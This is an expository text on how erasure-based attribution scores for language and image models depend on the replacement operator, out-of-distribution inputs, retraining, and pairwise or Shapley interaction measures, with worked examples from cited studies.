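The classifier relies on the word equally in all three rows, but the score falls almost to zero as the word becomes predictable. The last value of q, 0.9997, is the probability BERT gave "hot" in "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff". When a classifier judged whether this sentence contradicts one about people preparing cars for racing, "hot" and "air" both scored near zero, although human annotators had marked them as important. The scores stayed near zero each of the three times Pham and colleagues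 set the classifier's final layer to random values, so these scores reflect BERT's predictions more than the classifier's behavior.

Pham and colleagues conclude from the average probability of 0.81 that a restored word's score can't exceed 0.19. This limit holds for differences in probability, but they computed their scores from log-odds, as Kim and colleagues did. In log-odds, the middle row still reaches 2.43. The objection is therefore strongest for words that are almost certain from their context, like "hot", and weaker for a typical restored word.

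Harbecke and Alt interpret their score as the value of the information that a word adds, so zero could be the right score for "hot" if the rest of the text already implies it. But this doesn't measure which words the classifier used. "Hot", "air" and "balloons" can each score near zero because the other two imply it, even if the classifier relies on the whole phrase. Pham and colleagues suggest that replacement might work better for phrases. They note that leaving the original word out of the average would not solve the problem, because the other candidates for "hot" are so unlikely that they would produce odd texts. Leaving it out would also break Covert and colleagues' condition that the result must not depend on the erased value.

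### Deleting information and inserting misleading information

Averaging over words guessed from context avoids odd inputs, but may restore the information that erasure was meant to remove. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, set a stricter condition, that the replacement must be independent of the whole input and not only of the erased part. Zeros, average values and values from unrelated texts satisfy this condition, but a word that BERT infers from the rest of the sentence does not. Their method applies to any component of a model, such as a layer, an attention head (a unit that carries out an attention step) or the vector of a token.

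Even a replacement that doesn't depend on the input can harm the output in two ways. It deletes the information the component carried about this input, and it can insert misleading information, which Li and Janson call spoofing. The inserted value may make the model process the text as if it were a different one, or it may conflict with information in the remaining components and produce internal states that never arose in training. Only the harm from deletion measures the component's importance, but an ordinary ablation score includes both.

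To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson replace the component's value with the constant that does the least damage:

a* = the value of a that minimises E[L(M(x; a), M(x))].

Here M(x) is the model's normal output, M(x; a) is its output with the component set to a, L measures the difference between the two, and E is the average over a set of texts for some task. The search for a* starts from the component's average value and adjusts it step by step along the gradient.

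No replacement that is independent of the input can do less damage than the optimal constant. If the replacement is drawn at random, its expected loss is the average of the losses for the values it might take, and that average can't be lower than the smallest of them. The optimal constant and a vector of zeros both delete everything the component carried about the input, so Li and Janson attribute all the extra damage from the zeros to spoofing.

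They tested this on GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, with prompts in which Mary and John go to the store, Mary gives the apple to someone, and the model has to supply "John". For the median component, optimal ablation did 11% of the damage done by setting the component's value to zero, 33% of that done by using its average value, and 18% of that done by using its value from another prompt. By their account, nearly nine tenths of a typical zero-ablation score was spoofing. The choice of replacement also changed how the components ranked. A more careful operator, which takes the component's value from the same prompt with different names, gave a ranking that correlated more closely with the one from optimal ablation (0.91) than with the one from zero ablation (0.59).

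The optimal constant contains no information about the individual text, but it can still contain information about the task. If a component indicates in every prompt that the next word is a name, a constant can preserve that information, and the component then scores as unimportant even though the model relies on it. If the set has only one text, the best constant is the component's original value, and the score is zero. Optimal ablation can therefore rank components over many similar prompts, but it can't give a leave-one-out score for a word in a single review.

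### Repeating a benchmark with a different operator

Without a correct operator, researchers can still check whether their conclusions hold under a different one. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Jacobian Scopes* for a benchmark of gradient-based attribution methods. They propose three scores for how strongly a small change in a token's vector affects the output. Semantic Scope measures the effect on the logit of one word, Fisher Scope on the whole distribution over next tokens, and Temperature Scope on the model's confidence. They compared these with two older methods on six Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, using 1,000 story passages and 1,000 translations from German. For each method, they replaced the 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens it ranked highest with zero vectors and recorded how much the log-probability of the correct next token fell.

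With zero vectors, one of the three Scopes had the best or joint best mean in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, and significantly beat the better of the two older methods in 10. Liu and colleagues then repeated the benchmark with padding tokens, which the models processed like words, and a Scope came first or joint first in all 12. On Llama and Qwen, the best Scope stayed ahead of both older methods with either replacement. The check on Qwen is flawed because Qwen's padding token is also its end-of-text token. Liu and colleagues wanted to avoid tokens that mark the start or end of a text, because these can attract attention whatever the context.

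The rankings on Gemma changed when padding tokens replaced zero vectors. For the smaller Gemma model on the story passages, the methods produced falls between 0.69 and 1.67 with zero vectors, but all five scored 0.80 or 0.81 with padding tokens. For the larger Gemma model, the ranking on the translations reversed.

| Method | Fall with zero vectors | Fall with padding tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 1.34 | 0.42 |
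| Fisher Scope | 1.20 | 0.46 |
| Input × Gradient | 1.17 | 0.43 |
| Semantic Scope | 1.06 | 0.42 |
| Temperature Scope | 0.99 | 0.48 |
| Random tokens | 0.18 | 0.14 |

Integrated Gradients, one of the two older methods, went from first to joint last of the five, and Temperature Scope went from last to first. Integrated Gradients sums gradients along a path that starts from all-zero vectors, and it came first only in a test that replaced erased tokens with those same vectors. This resembles the bias that Pham and colleagues found, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Integrated Gradients did worst of the five on the smaller Gemma model with zero vectors.

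## Erased inputs unlike anything in training

Liu and colleagues' rankings on Gemma may have changed with the operator because the models had never met such damaged texts in training. As a general objection to erasure, the argument has four steps:

1. The model learned its task from whole texts.
2. A text with tokens deleted, masked or zeroed is unlike those texts.
3. The model's output on such a text may therefore reflect the text's strangeness and not the missing information.
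4. An erasure score thus mixes two effects, and nothing in the score separates them.

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model was trained on and the inputs it is tested on. An input unlike those in training is called out-of-distribution.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, made this argument about image classifiers and showed how large the effect can be. Their network classified 76.68% of intact test photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, accuracy dropped to 0.5%. But new networks trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels was therefore enough to classify most photographs, and the original network probably failed mainly because it wasn't trained on pictures like these. The comparison isn't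 exact, since the new networks may use clues that the original didn't use. It is also an extreme case, because erasing one word from a long review damages the input far less.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, agree that erased inputs cause trouble, but they reject the fourth step. They argue that, for one trained model, replacing a word is unambiguously what lowered its confidence, and that asking what the model would have done if the damaged text had been familiar means asking about a different model. Their own objection is that people expect the score to reflect what the model learned from data, but on inputs that the data didn't cover, the output also depends on the random numbers that initialised the network and on its designers' settings.

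One example is a BERT classifier that learns the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. Masking the only word always produces the same input, a lone mask token, which never occurred in the classifier's training data. If the classifier happens to give that input a 0.9 probability of being positive, then "superb", at 0.95, scores 0.05. With another initialisation, the lone mask might get 0.2, and the same word would score 0.75.

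In both versions of the argument, the doubtful step is inferring how the model used the word in the intact text from its response to a damaged one. The score itself can still be correct.

### Confident answers to meaningless remnants

Unfamiliar inputs can also leave a model too confident, which makes erased words look unimportant. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* by repeatedly removing the least important remaining word from an input for as long as the prediction stayed the same. To save time, they estimated each word's leave-one-out score from the gradient, which selected the same words as the exact scores did.

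The experiments used three tasks: answering a question about a paragraph (the SQuAD dataset), answering a question about a picture (VQA), and deciding whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither (SNLI). Only the question or the second sentence was shortened, to an average of between 1.5 and 2.3 words. When a question about what Tesla spent Astor's money on was cut to the single word "did", the model still gave the right answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

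For each task, Feng and colleagues then took 200 examples that the model had answered correctly, and showed the originals to one group of people and the remnants to another.

| Task | Human score on full input (%) | Human score on remnant (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Question about a paragraph | 80.6 | 31.7 |
| Question about a picture | 76.1 | 40.6 |
| Sentence pair: follows | 76.4 | 27.7 |
| Sentence pair: contradicts | 76.2 | 60.6 |
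| Sentence pair: neither | 55.4 | 52.7 |

When people had to choose between the words left after erasure and an equally short random selection of words, they picked the leftover words about half the time. Feng and colleagues attribute these nonsensical leftovers to model overconfidence, since ordinary training never teaches a model to assign low confidence to nonsense.

A remnant that confuses people may still contain a real shortcut to the label. Other researchers had already found that the label of an SNLI pair can often be predicted from the second sentence alone. Feng and colleagues gave 150 SNLI remnants to a model with a different architecture, and it chose the same label 81.3% of the time. The two models should have agreed on about a third of the remnants if the answers depended entirely on one network's random initialisation. At least some of the confidence must therefore come from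 patterns that both models learned from the data.

In another SQuAD example, the paragraph says where two football teams practised, and the question asks about the Broncos. Nobody could answer the question without the word "Broncos", but the model's confidence stays near 0.9 without it, so the word's leave-one-out score is close to zero. Feng and colleagues call this a failure of the model, and the score correctly shows that the model doesn't need the word. Leave-one-out scores miss cases where this strange behavior appears only after several removals.

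Feng and colleagues reduced the problem by fine-tuning the models to be as uncertain as possible on the remnants while staying correct on normal inputs. Accuracy on normal inputs changed by less than one percentage point. The average SQuAD remnant grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words, and people's scores on these remnants rose from 31.7% to 51.6%.

### Training on masked texts

Hase and colleagues also trained models on damaged texts, but to predict the original label rather than to express uncertainty. For each text in a training batch, they added a copy with only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens, chosen at random. A copy may lack the words that justified its label, so the model can't always be right and instead learns how often each label goes with the remaining tokens. Its output on an erased text can then be read as roughly the average over possible fillings that Covert and colleagues favour.

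To measure how unfamiliar each operator's texts were, Hase and colleagues removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens and recorded accuracy. They used ten training runs each of BERT and RoBERTa on SNLI and on SST-2, a set of short film reviews with two labels. Every operator removed the same tokens, so any difference in accuracy came from what took their place. After ordinary training, blocked attention and mask tokens reduced accuracy the least. On the film reviews, BERT's accuracy was up to 10.45 points lower with zero vectors than with mask tokens. Training BERT on masked copies of SNLI raised its accuracy on texts with tokens removed by up to 22.9 points and almost eliminated the differences between operators. Such training lowered accuracy on intact texts by 0.7 points, averaged over six datasets.

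Training on masked copies also changed explanations' scores. Hase and colleagues searched at random for sets of tokens with the best sufficiency or comprehensiveness. On SNLI, the best sufficiency for ordinary models averaged −1.5 points, meaning that the models were slightly more confident when given fragments of the text than when given all of it. After the training, it averaged 15.4. On BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about passages, comprehensiveness fell from 55.8 to 31.6. Sufficiency changed little on the other datasets.

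Hase and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar inputs make it too easy to score well on both metrics, because a search can find fragments that push an ordinary model's confidence to 0 or 1. But a model trained on fragments may also rely on several clues where an ordinary model relies on one. Removing its most important tokens would then lower its confidence less, even if unfamiliarity affected neither model.

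### One explanation, two operators

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, left the models unchanged and measured how often two erasure operators lead to different verdicts on the same explanation. They tested seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on 500 examples from each of four English tasks: short film reviews (SST-2), long film reviews (IMDB), sentence pairs (e-SNLI) and news topics (AG News). They ranked the tokens by attention weights or by gradients and kept the top 20%. One operator deletes the remaining tokens. The other, retrieval infill, replaces them with tokens from other examples, after filtering out tokens that hint at a label.

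Let s be the model's score for its prediction. The share of the prediction that survives is

(s(text after erasure) − s(empty text)) / (s(full text) − s(empty text)).

In one illustration, "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" has a score of 0.78, and an empty text has 0.50. Keeping only "gorgeous" and "seductive" and deleting the other words gives 0.72, which preserves 79% of the difference between those two scores. Infilling the other words instead gives 0.61, which preserves only 39%.

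Basu and Chakraborty compare each explanation with 50 random sets of the same number of tokens, erased with the same operator. This removes part of the distribution-shift problem, because erasing the random sets leaves equally damaged texts. The win rate is the share of random sets that the explanation beats. A random explanation would score about 50%, and they count anything above 55% as positive evidence. The table shows win rates for attention.

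| Model and task | Deletion (%) | Infilling (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, sentence pairs | 86.4 | 42.6 |
| DeepSeek, short reviews | 62.2 | 53.9 |
| GPT-2, short reviews | 60.6 | 52.4 |
| LFM2, news topics | 57.0 | 51.1 |
| Llama 3.1, long reviews | 52.5 | 75.3 |
| Qwen 2.5, sentence pairs | 77.3 | 77.5 |

Changing the operator moved 5 of the 28 attention results across the 55% threshold, and the table lists all five above the result for Qwen. Most changes were much smaller, and in half of the settings the win rate moved by less than three points.

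Deletion gave a higher win rate than infilling in 14 of the 21 settings with shorter texts, but on long reviews infilling gave the higher rate for four of the seven models. Basu and Chakraborty suggest this is because deleting most of a long review damages it severely, while infilling preserves its length. The direction of deletion's error varies, so no fixed adjustment would correct its scores.

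With deletion, explanations did worse than random tokens in 18 of 56 settings, and 14 of those 18 used gradients. Six of the 18 win rates were within three percentage points of 50%, too close to distinguish from chance, but others were clear failures. In one short review, the gradient ranking placed "a" above "gorgeous", "witty" and "seductive", and it beat none of the random sets.

Comparing with random erasures also changes verdicts when there is only one operator. In a separate test on steps of written reasoning, Basu and Chakraborty compared win rates with plain comprehensiveness, counting a value above 0.5 as positive. The two measures disagreed in 53 cases, and in 49 of them only plain comprehensiveness was positive. Removing steps always harmed the output, but removing random steps often did as much harm as removing the selected ones.

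ICE tests sets of tokens and erases four fifths of each text, so its figures don't apply to leave-one-out scores, which leave almost the whole text in place. A gap between the operators also doesn't show which result is right. Basu and Chakraborty present infilling as an in-distribution alternative to deletion, but their own example of infilled text, "gorgeous a seductive an", isn't normal English either. Results also vary with the wording of the prompt. Across five wordings, GPT-2's win rate for attention on short reviews ranged from 43.4% to 72.7%.

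How unusual an erasure operator's output is depends on the model. Mask tokens were among the least harmful replacements for BERT, which was trained to fill them in, but GPT-2 had no such training. When Basu and Chakraborty replaced tokens in 100 short reviews with unknown-word or padding tokens, GPT-2's attention explanations had win rates of about 13%, compared with 60% when they deleted the tokens.

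### Retraining after removal

One way to make damaged inputs familiar is to train new models on them. Hooker and colleagues do this with a procedure called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). They erase the pixels that an explanation method ranks highest from every training and test photograph, train new networks on the result and measure their accuracy. A good ranking should lower accuracy more than a random one. None of the three basic methods they tested, including gradients and Integrated Gradients, beat a random ranking. ROAR also takes a lot of computation, since testing 18 rankings at five levels of erasure on three datasets, with five networks each time, means training 1,350 networks.

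In *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) adapt the procedure to text and address a problem caused by redundancy. In "The movie is great. I really liked it.", a classifier may rely on "great", but one retrained with "great" masked can learn to use "liked" instead. Accuracy then stays high even though the ranking correctly put "great" first. They therefore recompute the ranking after each round of masking and retraining, so that "liked" moves up and is masked next.

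Their results varied greatly between models and tasks. On their scale, 0 means no better than random and 100 means that accuracy falls immediately to the level reached with everything masked. On SNLI, Integrated Gradients scored −13.9 with an LSTM classifier and 56.7 with RoBERTa.

Retraining on masked inputs can leak the label, because each ranking explains one label and determines which words are masked. If experimenters mask "bad" only in negative reviews, a new classifier can learn that any review still containing "bad" is positive. Madsen and colleagues argue that this leak can make a ranking look less faithful than it is, but never more. For images, *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that evaluation by retraining has a persistent bias connected with how blurry an attribution map is.

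Critics reply that a retrained model is not the model being explained. Hooker and colleagues concede that the two models differ, and Madsen and colleagues say their test evaluates an architecture rather than a specific trained model. *GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR as a measure of which features matter in the dataset.

Whether the reply succeeds depends on the result of retraining. If networks retrained without the erased parts are less accurate than the original, the original must have used something in those parts, provided that retraining went as well as the first training. But if accuracy stays the same, the original may still have relied on the erased parts, as Li and colleagues found with dimension 31 of the word vectors.

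An experiment that Hooker and colleagues present in favour of ROAR illustrates the second case. They generated data with 16 features according to

x = a·z/10 + d·η + ε/10,

where the label is 1 if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The vector a is nonzero only for the first four features, so only these carry information about the label. The number η is noise that affects all 16 features, and ε is small noise specific to each. They fitted a linear model and erased the twelve uninformative features first, which is the worst possible order. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining. With retraining, it held until the informative features began to disappear. Hooker and colleagues conclude that erasure without retraining wrongly rewards a bad ranking.

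In the formula, the shared noise η is roughly ten times as large as the signal, and a least-squares model generally uses all 16 features to cancel it. The twelve features contain no information about the label by themselves, but the model needs them to subtract η from the other four. Erasing them leaves noise in the prediction, so the fall in accuracy correctly shows that the original model relied on them. The retrained model did not need them because it had learned to cancel the noise with the other four alone.

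### Fine-tuning with masks

The reply no longer applies if researchers train a model with masks once, then use and explain that same model. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, propose this for models such as RoBERTa, which they fine-tuned on 16 classification datasets. They leave half of each training batch intact and mask the other half at random rates between 0% and 100%. They can then test an explanation without further training. They mask the top-ranked tokens in steps, recompute the ranking after each step, and compare the model's accuracy with its accuracy when random tokens are masked.

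Masks chosen by an attribution method may still form patterns that random masks rarely do. Madsen and colleagues therefore compare the model's internal vectors on texts masked this way with its vectors on randomly masked texts. They acknowledge that a statistical test like this can detect unfamiliar texts but cannot prove that a text is familiar. They also report that attribution methods that mask tokens became consistently more faithful after the new training. Familiar masks may well have improved the scores, but the faithfulness test also masks tokens. It therefore has the bias that Pham and colleagues described, which favours attribution methods that erase tokens the same way the test does.

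Training with masks requires fine-tuning the model, and the explanation then applies only to the fine-tuned version. Basu and Chakraborty raise this objection against F-Fidelity, a 2025 method that, by their account, also fine-tunes a model on perturbed inputs and takes hours for each dataset. They want to know whether an explanation is faithful to the model as deployed. The objection is decisive for a language model whose weights researchers can't change. The developers of a new classifier can avoid it by deploying the version trained with masks.

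### Realistic texts and equal amounts of information

An experimenter can also change the replacement text instead of the model. In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) mask the 10% of a text that an attribution method ranks highest, then have a second language model, the editor, fill the gaps to try to change the predicted label. If the label stays the same, they mask another 10%, up to half of the text. They consider the attribution method that needs the fewest masks the most faithful.

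They checked whether the edited texts were out-of-distribution for two versions of Gemma-2b, one fine-tuned on the task and one tuned to follow instructions in general. They flagged a text if the model gave it a lower probability than 99% of the original sentences. The table gives the range across three attribution methods on short film reviews.

| Replacement | Flagged by fine-tuned model (%) | Flagged by instruction-tuned model (%) |
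|---|---|---|
| Text from an editor | 0.4–2.0 | 1.3–10.9 |
| Deletion | 0.3–2.3 | 19.9–81.4 |
| Blocked attention | 0–0.1 | 62.6–80.9 |
| Mask token | 0–0.5 | 93.3–98.5 |
| Unknown-word token | 0.6–1.8 | 97.3–99.8 |

For the instruction-tuned model, most forms of erasure clearly produce strange inputs. The low figures for the fine-tuned model are harder to interpret. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh cite evidence that fine-tuning weakens the general knowledge of language needed to recognise odd text, so the model may no longer detect it. But the rankings of attribution methods obtained with the fine-tuned model agreed across all the replacements, while those obtained with the instruction-tuned model agreed well only when editors supplied the text.

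An editor that keeps the text realistic by changing "great" to "awful" also adds new evidence, much like the spoofing that Li and Janson describe. The test then measures how easily new words in certain positions can change the prediction, not how much removing the old words would affect it. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh warn that an editor may also exploit the model's shortcuts. On news topics, no attribution method consistently beat random selection for the instruction-tuned model.

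Another proposal softens the erasure by keeping each token's vector with a probability equal to its attribution score and setting it to zero otherwise. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, point out that an attribution method with higher scores then keeps more of the text and can look better for that reason alone. Suppose one method scores three tokens 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and another scores them 0.81, 0.36 and 0.09. Both rank the tokens in the same order, but the first keeps 1.8 tokens on average and the second keeps 1.26.

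Huang and Chan raise all of a method's scores to a power α, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of tokens. Here α = 2 turns the first set of scores into the second, removing the unfair difference. They also propose a version of the test that fixes the attention weights at their values for the intact text, so that zeroed vectors can't change where the model attends. Both changes make comparisons between attribution methods fairer, but the model still receives zero vectors that did not appear in training.

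## Erasing two tokens to measure how they interact

Even if every erased text resembled the model's training data, erasing one token at a time would still miss how tokens interact. In the earlier review that contains both "superb" and "wonderful", suppose the logit for "positive" is 2.1 with both words, 2 with only one of them and 0 with neither. Each word's leave-one-out score is then 0.1, but erasing both words lowers the logit by 2.1, more than ten times the sum of the two scores.

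The opposite of this redundancy is conjunction, where two words matter only in combination. In a classifier that flags mentions of death, "kicked" and "bucket" might raise the logit by 2 together but have no effect separately. Erasing either word then removes the whole effect, so each word scores 2 and the scores sum to 4.

Redundancy can involve far more than two tokens. *Attributing to interactions with GCPD and GWPD* (MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris, 2023) gives the example of a classifier that recognises French. In a long sentence, replacing any one word with an English word hardly changes the classifier's output, so no single word seems to matter.

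Components inside a model can be redundant too. MacLeod and colleagues cite a study of GPT-2 small that used sentences like the earlier one about Mary and John. It found several "name-mover" attention heads that supply the missing name and are at least partly redundant with each other. It also found backup heads that seem to supply the name only when the main ones don't. If an experimenter erases a main head, the backups can make up for part of the loss, so the head's score may be much smaller than its contribution in the intact model.

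### The pairwise ablation score

If two tokens contribute independently, the effect of erasing both equals the sum of their leave-one-out scores. The pairwise ablation score measures the departure from this rule:

[f(x) − f(x without i)] + [f(x) − f(x without j)] − [f(x) − f(x without i and j)]

= f(x) − f(x without i) − f(x without j) + f(x without i and j).

It needs four model outputs. The table adds a fourth invented case, a detector of unmatched quotation marks, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two marks is present.

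| Pair | Both | First only | Second only | Neither | Sum of single scores | Joint effect | Pairwise score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "superb", "wonderful" | 2.1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.2 | 2.1 | −1.9 |
| "kicked", "bucket" | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| "not", "bad" | 1 | −0.5 | −2 | 0 | 4.5 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Two quotation marks | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | −2 |

The pairwise score is also how much one token's effect changes when the other is present. "Not" raises the logit by 3 when "bad" is present and lowers it by 0.5 when it isn't, a difference of 3.5. The effect of "bad" likewise changes by 3.5 when "not" is present.

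Redundant evidence for a label gives a negative score and a conjunction gives a positive one, but the sign alone doesn't identify the kind of interaction. The quotation marks cancel each other out, yet their score of −2 is close to the redundant words' −1.9. The sign also reverses when the evidence counts against the label. If two insults lower the logit by 2 each but by only 2.1 together, their score is +1.9.

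*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) reports this pattern in a model of house prices. In most of the influential pairs, the two features were substitutes for each other. When the predicted price was below average, the features' separate effects were negative and the pairwise scores were positive. A pairwise score is therefore hard to interpret without the two single scores.

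Papers also differ in the order of subtraction, so their scores can't be compared without checking the formula. Some subtract the sum of the single effects from the joint effect, which reverses every sign and gives redundant praise a score of +1.9.

To check for interactions among more than two components with little computation, MacLeod and colleagues suggest erasing the whole set at once and comparing the resulting change with the sum of the changes from erasing each component alone. If the two differ, some of the components interact, but the check doesn't identify which ones. If they are equal, there may be no interactions, or positive and negative ones may cancel.

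### Logits and probabilities give different interactions

A pairwise score of zero means that two effects add up, but whether they do depends on the scale used to measure the output. Suppose each of two words adds 2 to a logit, so that the logit is 0 with neither word, 2 with one and 4 with both. The pairwise score is 4 − 2 − 2 + 0 = 0. The corresponding probabilities are 0.50, 0.88 and 0.98, and their pairwise score is about −0.28. The second word adds less probability than the first because the probability is already close to its maximum of 1.

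| Logit with neither, one and both words | Score in logits | Score in probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 2, 4 | 0 | −0.28 |
| 0, 2, 5 | 1 | −0.27 |
| 0, 2, 2.1 | −1.9 | −0.37 |

In the second row, the words reinforce each other in logits but look redundant in probabilities. The third row, "superb" and "wonderful", has a clearly different logit score from the first row, where the words don't interact at all, but the two rows have similar scores in probabilities. The scores differ again in log-probabilities, where the first row gets −0.46.

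The right scale depends on the question. Probabilities suit questions about how certain the model's answer is, while logits suit questions about how the model combines evidence, because logits leave out the flattening added by the final softmax function. For example, *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) measures interactions in film reviews on the logit of the positive label. For generated text, it uses the log-perplexity of the model's original response, which is an average of log-probabilities.

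### Interactions change with the rest of the text

The tokens left in place are the context of a pairwise measurement, and they can change its result. Suppose a classifier detects good wishes. "Break", "a" and "leg" each add 1 to its logit, and all three together add another 6. The pairwise score of "break" and "leg" is then 9 − 2 − 2 + 1 = 6 with "a" in place and 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0 with "a" erased.

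The pairwise ablation score uses only one context, in which all the other tokens are in place. But a pair in a text of n tokens has 2^(n−2) possible contexts, or 262,144 for 20 tokens. To compare the ways of combining them, let f(T) be the output when only the tokens in T are left, and write

Δ(T) = f(T with i and j) − f(T with i) − f(T with j) + f(T),

where T contains neither i nor j. The pairwise ablation score is Δ of all the other tokens.

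The Shapley interaction index averages over all contexts:

Σ_T [t! (n − t − 2)! / (n − 1)!] · Δ(T),

where t is the number of tokens in T. It gives the same total weight to every context size from 0 to n − 2. The Shapley-Taylor index, which Dhamdhere and colleagues introduced, is

(2/n) Σ_T Δ(T) / C(n − 1, t),

where C(n − 1, t) is the number of ways to choose t things from n − 1. It puts all the tokens in a random order, computes Δ for the tokens that come before both i and j, and averages over all orders. The earlier of two tokens tends to come near the start, so this index favours small contexts. In a text of 20 tokens, the empty context gets 10% of the weight and the full context about 0.5%, whereas the Shapley interaction index gives each of them 5.3%. Most of a Shapley-Taylor score therefore comes from texts with many missing tokens, so the problem of unfamiliar inputs affects it more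 than it affects the pairwise ablation score.

Archipelago, a 2020 method by Tsang and colleagues, works in two stages, as Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, describe it. It first groups tokens whose pairs have effects that don't add up. It then scores each group by the output with only that group in place, minus the output with everything erased. For tokens that are either present or absent, the detection score in the first stage is

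½ [Δ(all other tokens)² + Δ(no other tokens)²].

The score uses only the two extreme contexts. Squaring stops a positive interaction in one context from cancelling a negative one in the other, but it also removes the sign.

The table shows these measures for the "break a leg" classifier and for an invented spam filter, which outputs 1 if a message contains at least two of three suspicious words and 0 otherwise. The example message contains all three.

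| Measure | Each pair in "break a leg" | Each pair in the spam message |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise ablation score | 6 | −1 |
| Shapley interaction index | 3 | 0 |
| Shapley-Taylor index | 2 | 1/3 |
| Archipelago's detection score | 18 | 1 |

For the spam message, the signs differ because the interaction itself changes with the context. The filter still flags the full message if any one suspicious word is erased, so each pair is redundant and Δ is −1. With the third word gone, the filter needs both remaining words to flag the message, so Δ is +1. Dhamdhere and colleagues find it unexpected that the Shapley interaction index is 0, since the filter depends entirely on combinations of words. But 0 is the correct average of −1 and +1, which cancel even though the words interact in both contexts.

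Dhamdhere and colleagues prefer their own index because its scores add up to the whole change in the logit. In "break a leg", the three words score 1 each and the three pairs 2 each, which gives the full change of 9. With the Shapley interaction index, the pairs alone sum to 9, leaving nothing for the separate words. Subtracting half of a word's interactions from its Shapley value corrects the total, but here it leaves each word with 3 − 3 = 0, even though each adds 1 by itself. Scores with the right total are easier to read as shares of a prediction, but they don't describe the intact text any better. In the intact text, "break" and "leg" interact with a strength of 6.

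### Interactions relative to typical inputs

The measures so far compare a token with its absence. MacLeod and colleagues instead replace an input with values drawn from other examples, and ask how much of the output remains unexplained after allowing for each input's separate effect. Let x₀ and y₀ be the actual values of two inputs, and X and Y the values they take across the data. The interaction is the output f(x₀, y₀) minus three quantities:

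- the average output over the data, E[f(X, Y)];
- the effect of x₀ when Y varies, E_Y f(x₀, Y) − E_X E_Y f(X, Y);
- the effect of y₀ when X varies, E_X f(X, y₀) − E_X E_Y f(X, Y).

The first average keeps each X with the Y from the same example, while E_X E_Y draws the two separately. If X and Y are independent, both averages are the same, and the interaction becomes

f(x₀, y₀) − E_X f(X, y₀) − E_Y f(x₀, Y) + E_X E_Y f(X, Y).

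This is the pairwise ablation score with random replacement as the removal operator.

MacLeod and colleagues illustrate the general formula with the product f(x, y) = x · y, for which it gives

(x₀ − E[X]) (y₀ − E[Y]) − Cov(X, Y).

The covariance, Cov(X, Y), measures how much the two inputs tend to be high or low together. Suppose x₀ = 3 and y₀ = 2, and both inputs average 1. If the inputs are independent, the interaction is 2 × 1 = 2. If their covariance is 0.5, it falls to 1.5, because high values of both are then less surprising. Erasing with zeros gives 6 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 6 in both cases. If x₀ is average and the inputs are independent, the resampling score is 0, even though the function only multiplies them. The resampling score thus depends on how unusual the values are as well as on how the model combines them.

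The baseline, the two separate effects and the interaction add up exactly to f(x₀, y₀), and MacLeod and colleagues extend the decomposition to any number of inputs. Listing only the separate effects therefore assumes that all the interactions are small, which an experimenter can check. They also suggest looking for new interactions in a deployed model as a sign that it is behaving differently than it did under supervision, but they leave testing this to future research.

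### What pairwise scores show about language

Dhamdhere and colleagues computed Shapley-Taylor interaction scores for a convolutional network on 100 film reviews, replacing erased words with zero vectors. In a review saying that fans "won't be disappointed", the interaction for negation amounted to 78% of the total change in the output. "Both" strengthened "inspiring" by 10% of the total. The interaction between "crisp" and the word "A" at the start of a review was 48% of the total, although "A" had almost no effect by itself. They suggest that "crisp" counts for more at the beginning of a review.

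They chose these examples because they looked interesting, so the examples don't show how common such interactions are. Scoring all the words took too much computation, so they first used Integrated Gradients to find a few influential words and then computed interactions only among those. This first step can exclude a word that has little influence on its own but matters in combination with another.

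In *Knowing Your Nonlinearities*, Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues (2024) looked for general patterns instead of single examples. They estimated the Shapley-Taylor index for pairs of tokens in Wikipedia text, using GPT-2, which predicts each token from the ones before it, and BERT, which fills in masked tokens. They erased tokens by replacing them with padding. The output was the model's whole vector of probabilities, so each interaction was also a vector. They scored each interaction by its vector's length, divided by the length of the output vector for the intact text. A length has no sign, so the scores don't distinguish redundancy from conjunction.

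In both models, interaction weakened as the two tokens moved further apart and as the pair moved further from the predicted token. Singhvi and colleagues conclude that the models treat distant text more like an unordered collection of words. Measuring interaction in probabilities may explain part of the pattern. Erasing tokens close to the predicted one probably changes its probability more, and large changes in probability produce interactions even where the effects on the logits add up.

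The published version of the study, *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure* (Singhvi, Misra and colleagues, 2025), compares pairs of tokens that are the same distance apart. In both models, tokens from the same fixed expression interacted more than the average pair. The effect was larger for idioms such as "close call", whose words lose their usual meanings, than for phrases such as "near miss", whose words keep them. The words in both kinds of phrase often occur together, so Singhvi and colleagues argue that the difference comes from meaning and not only from frequency.

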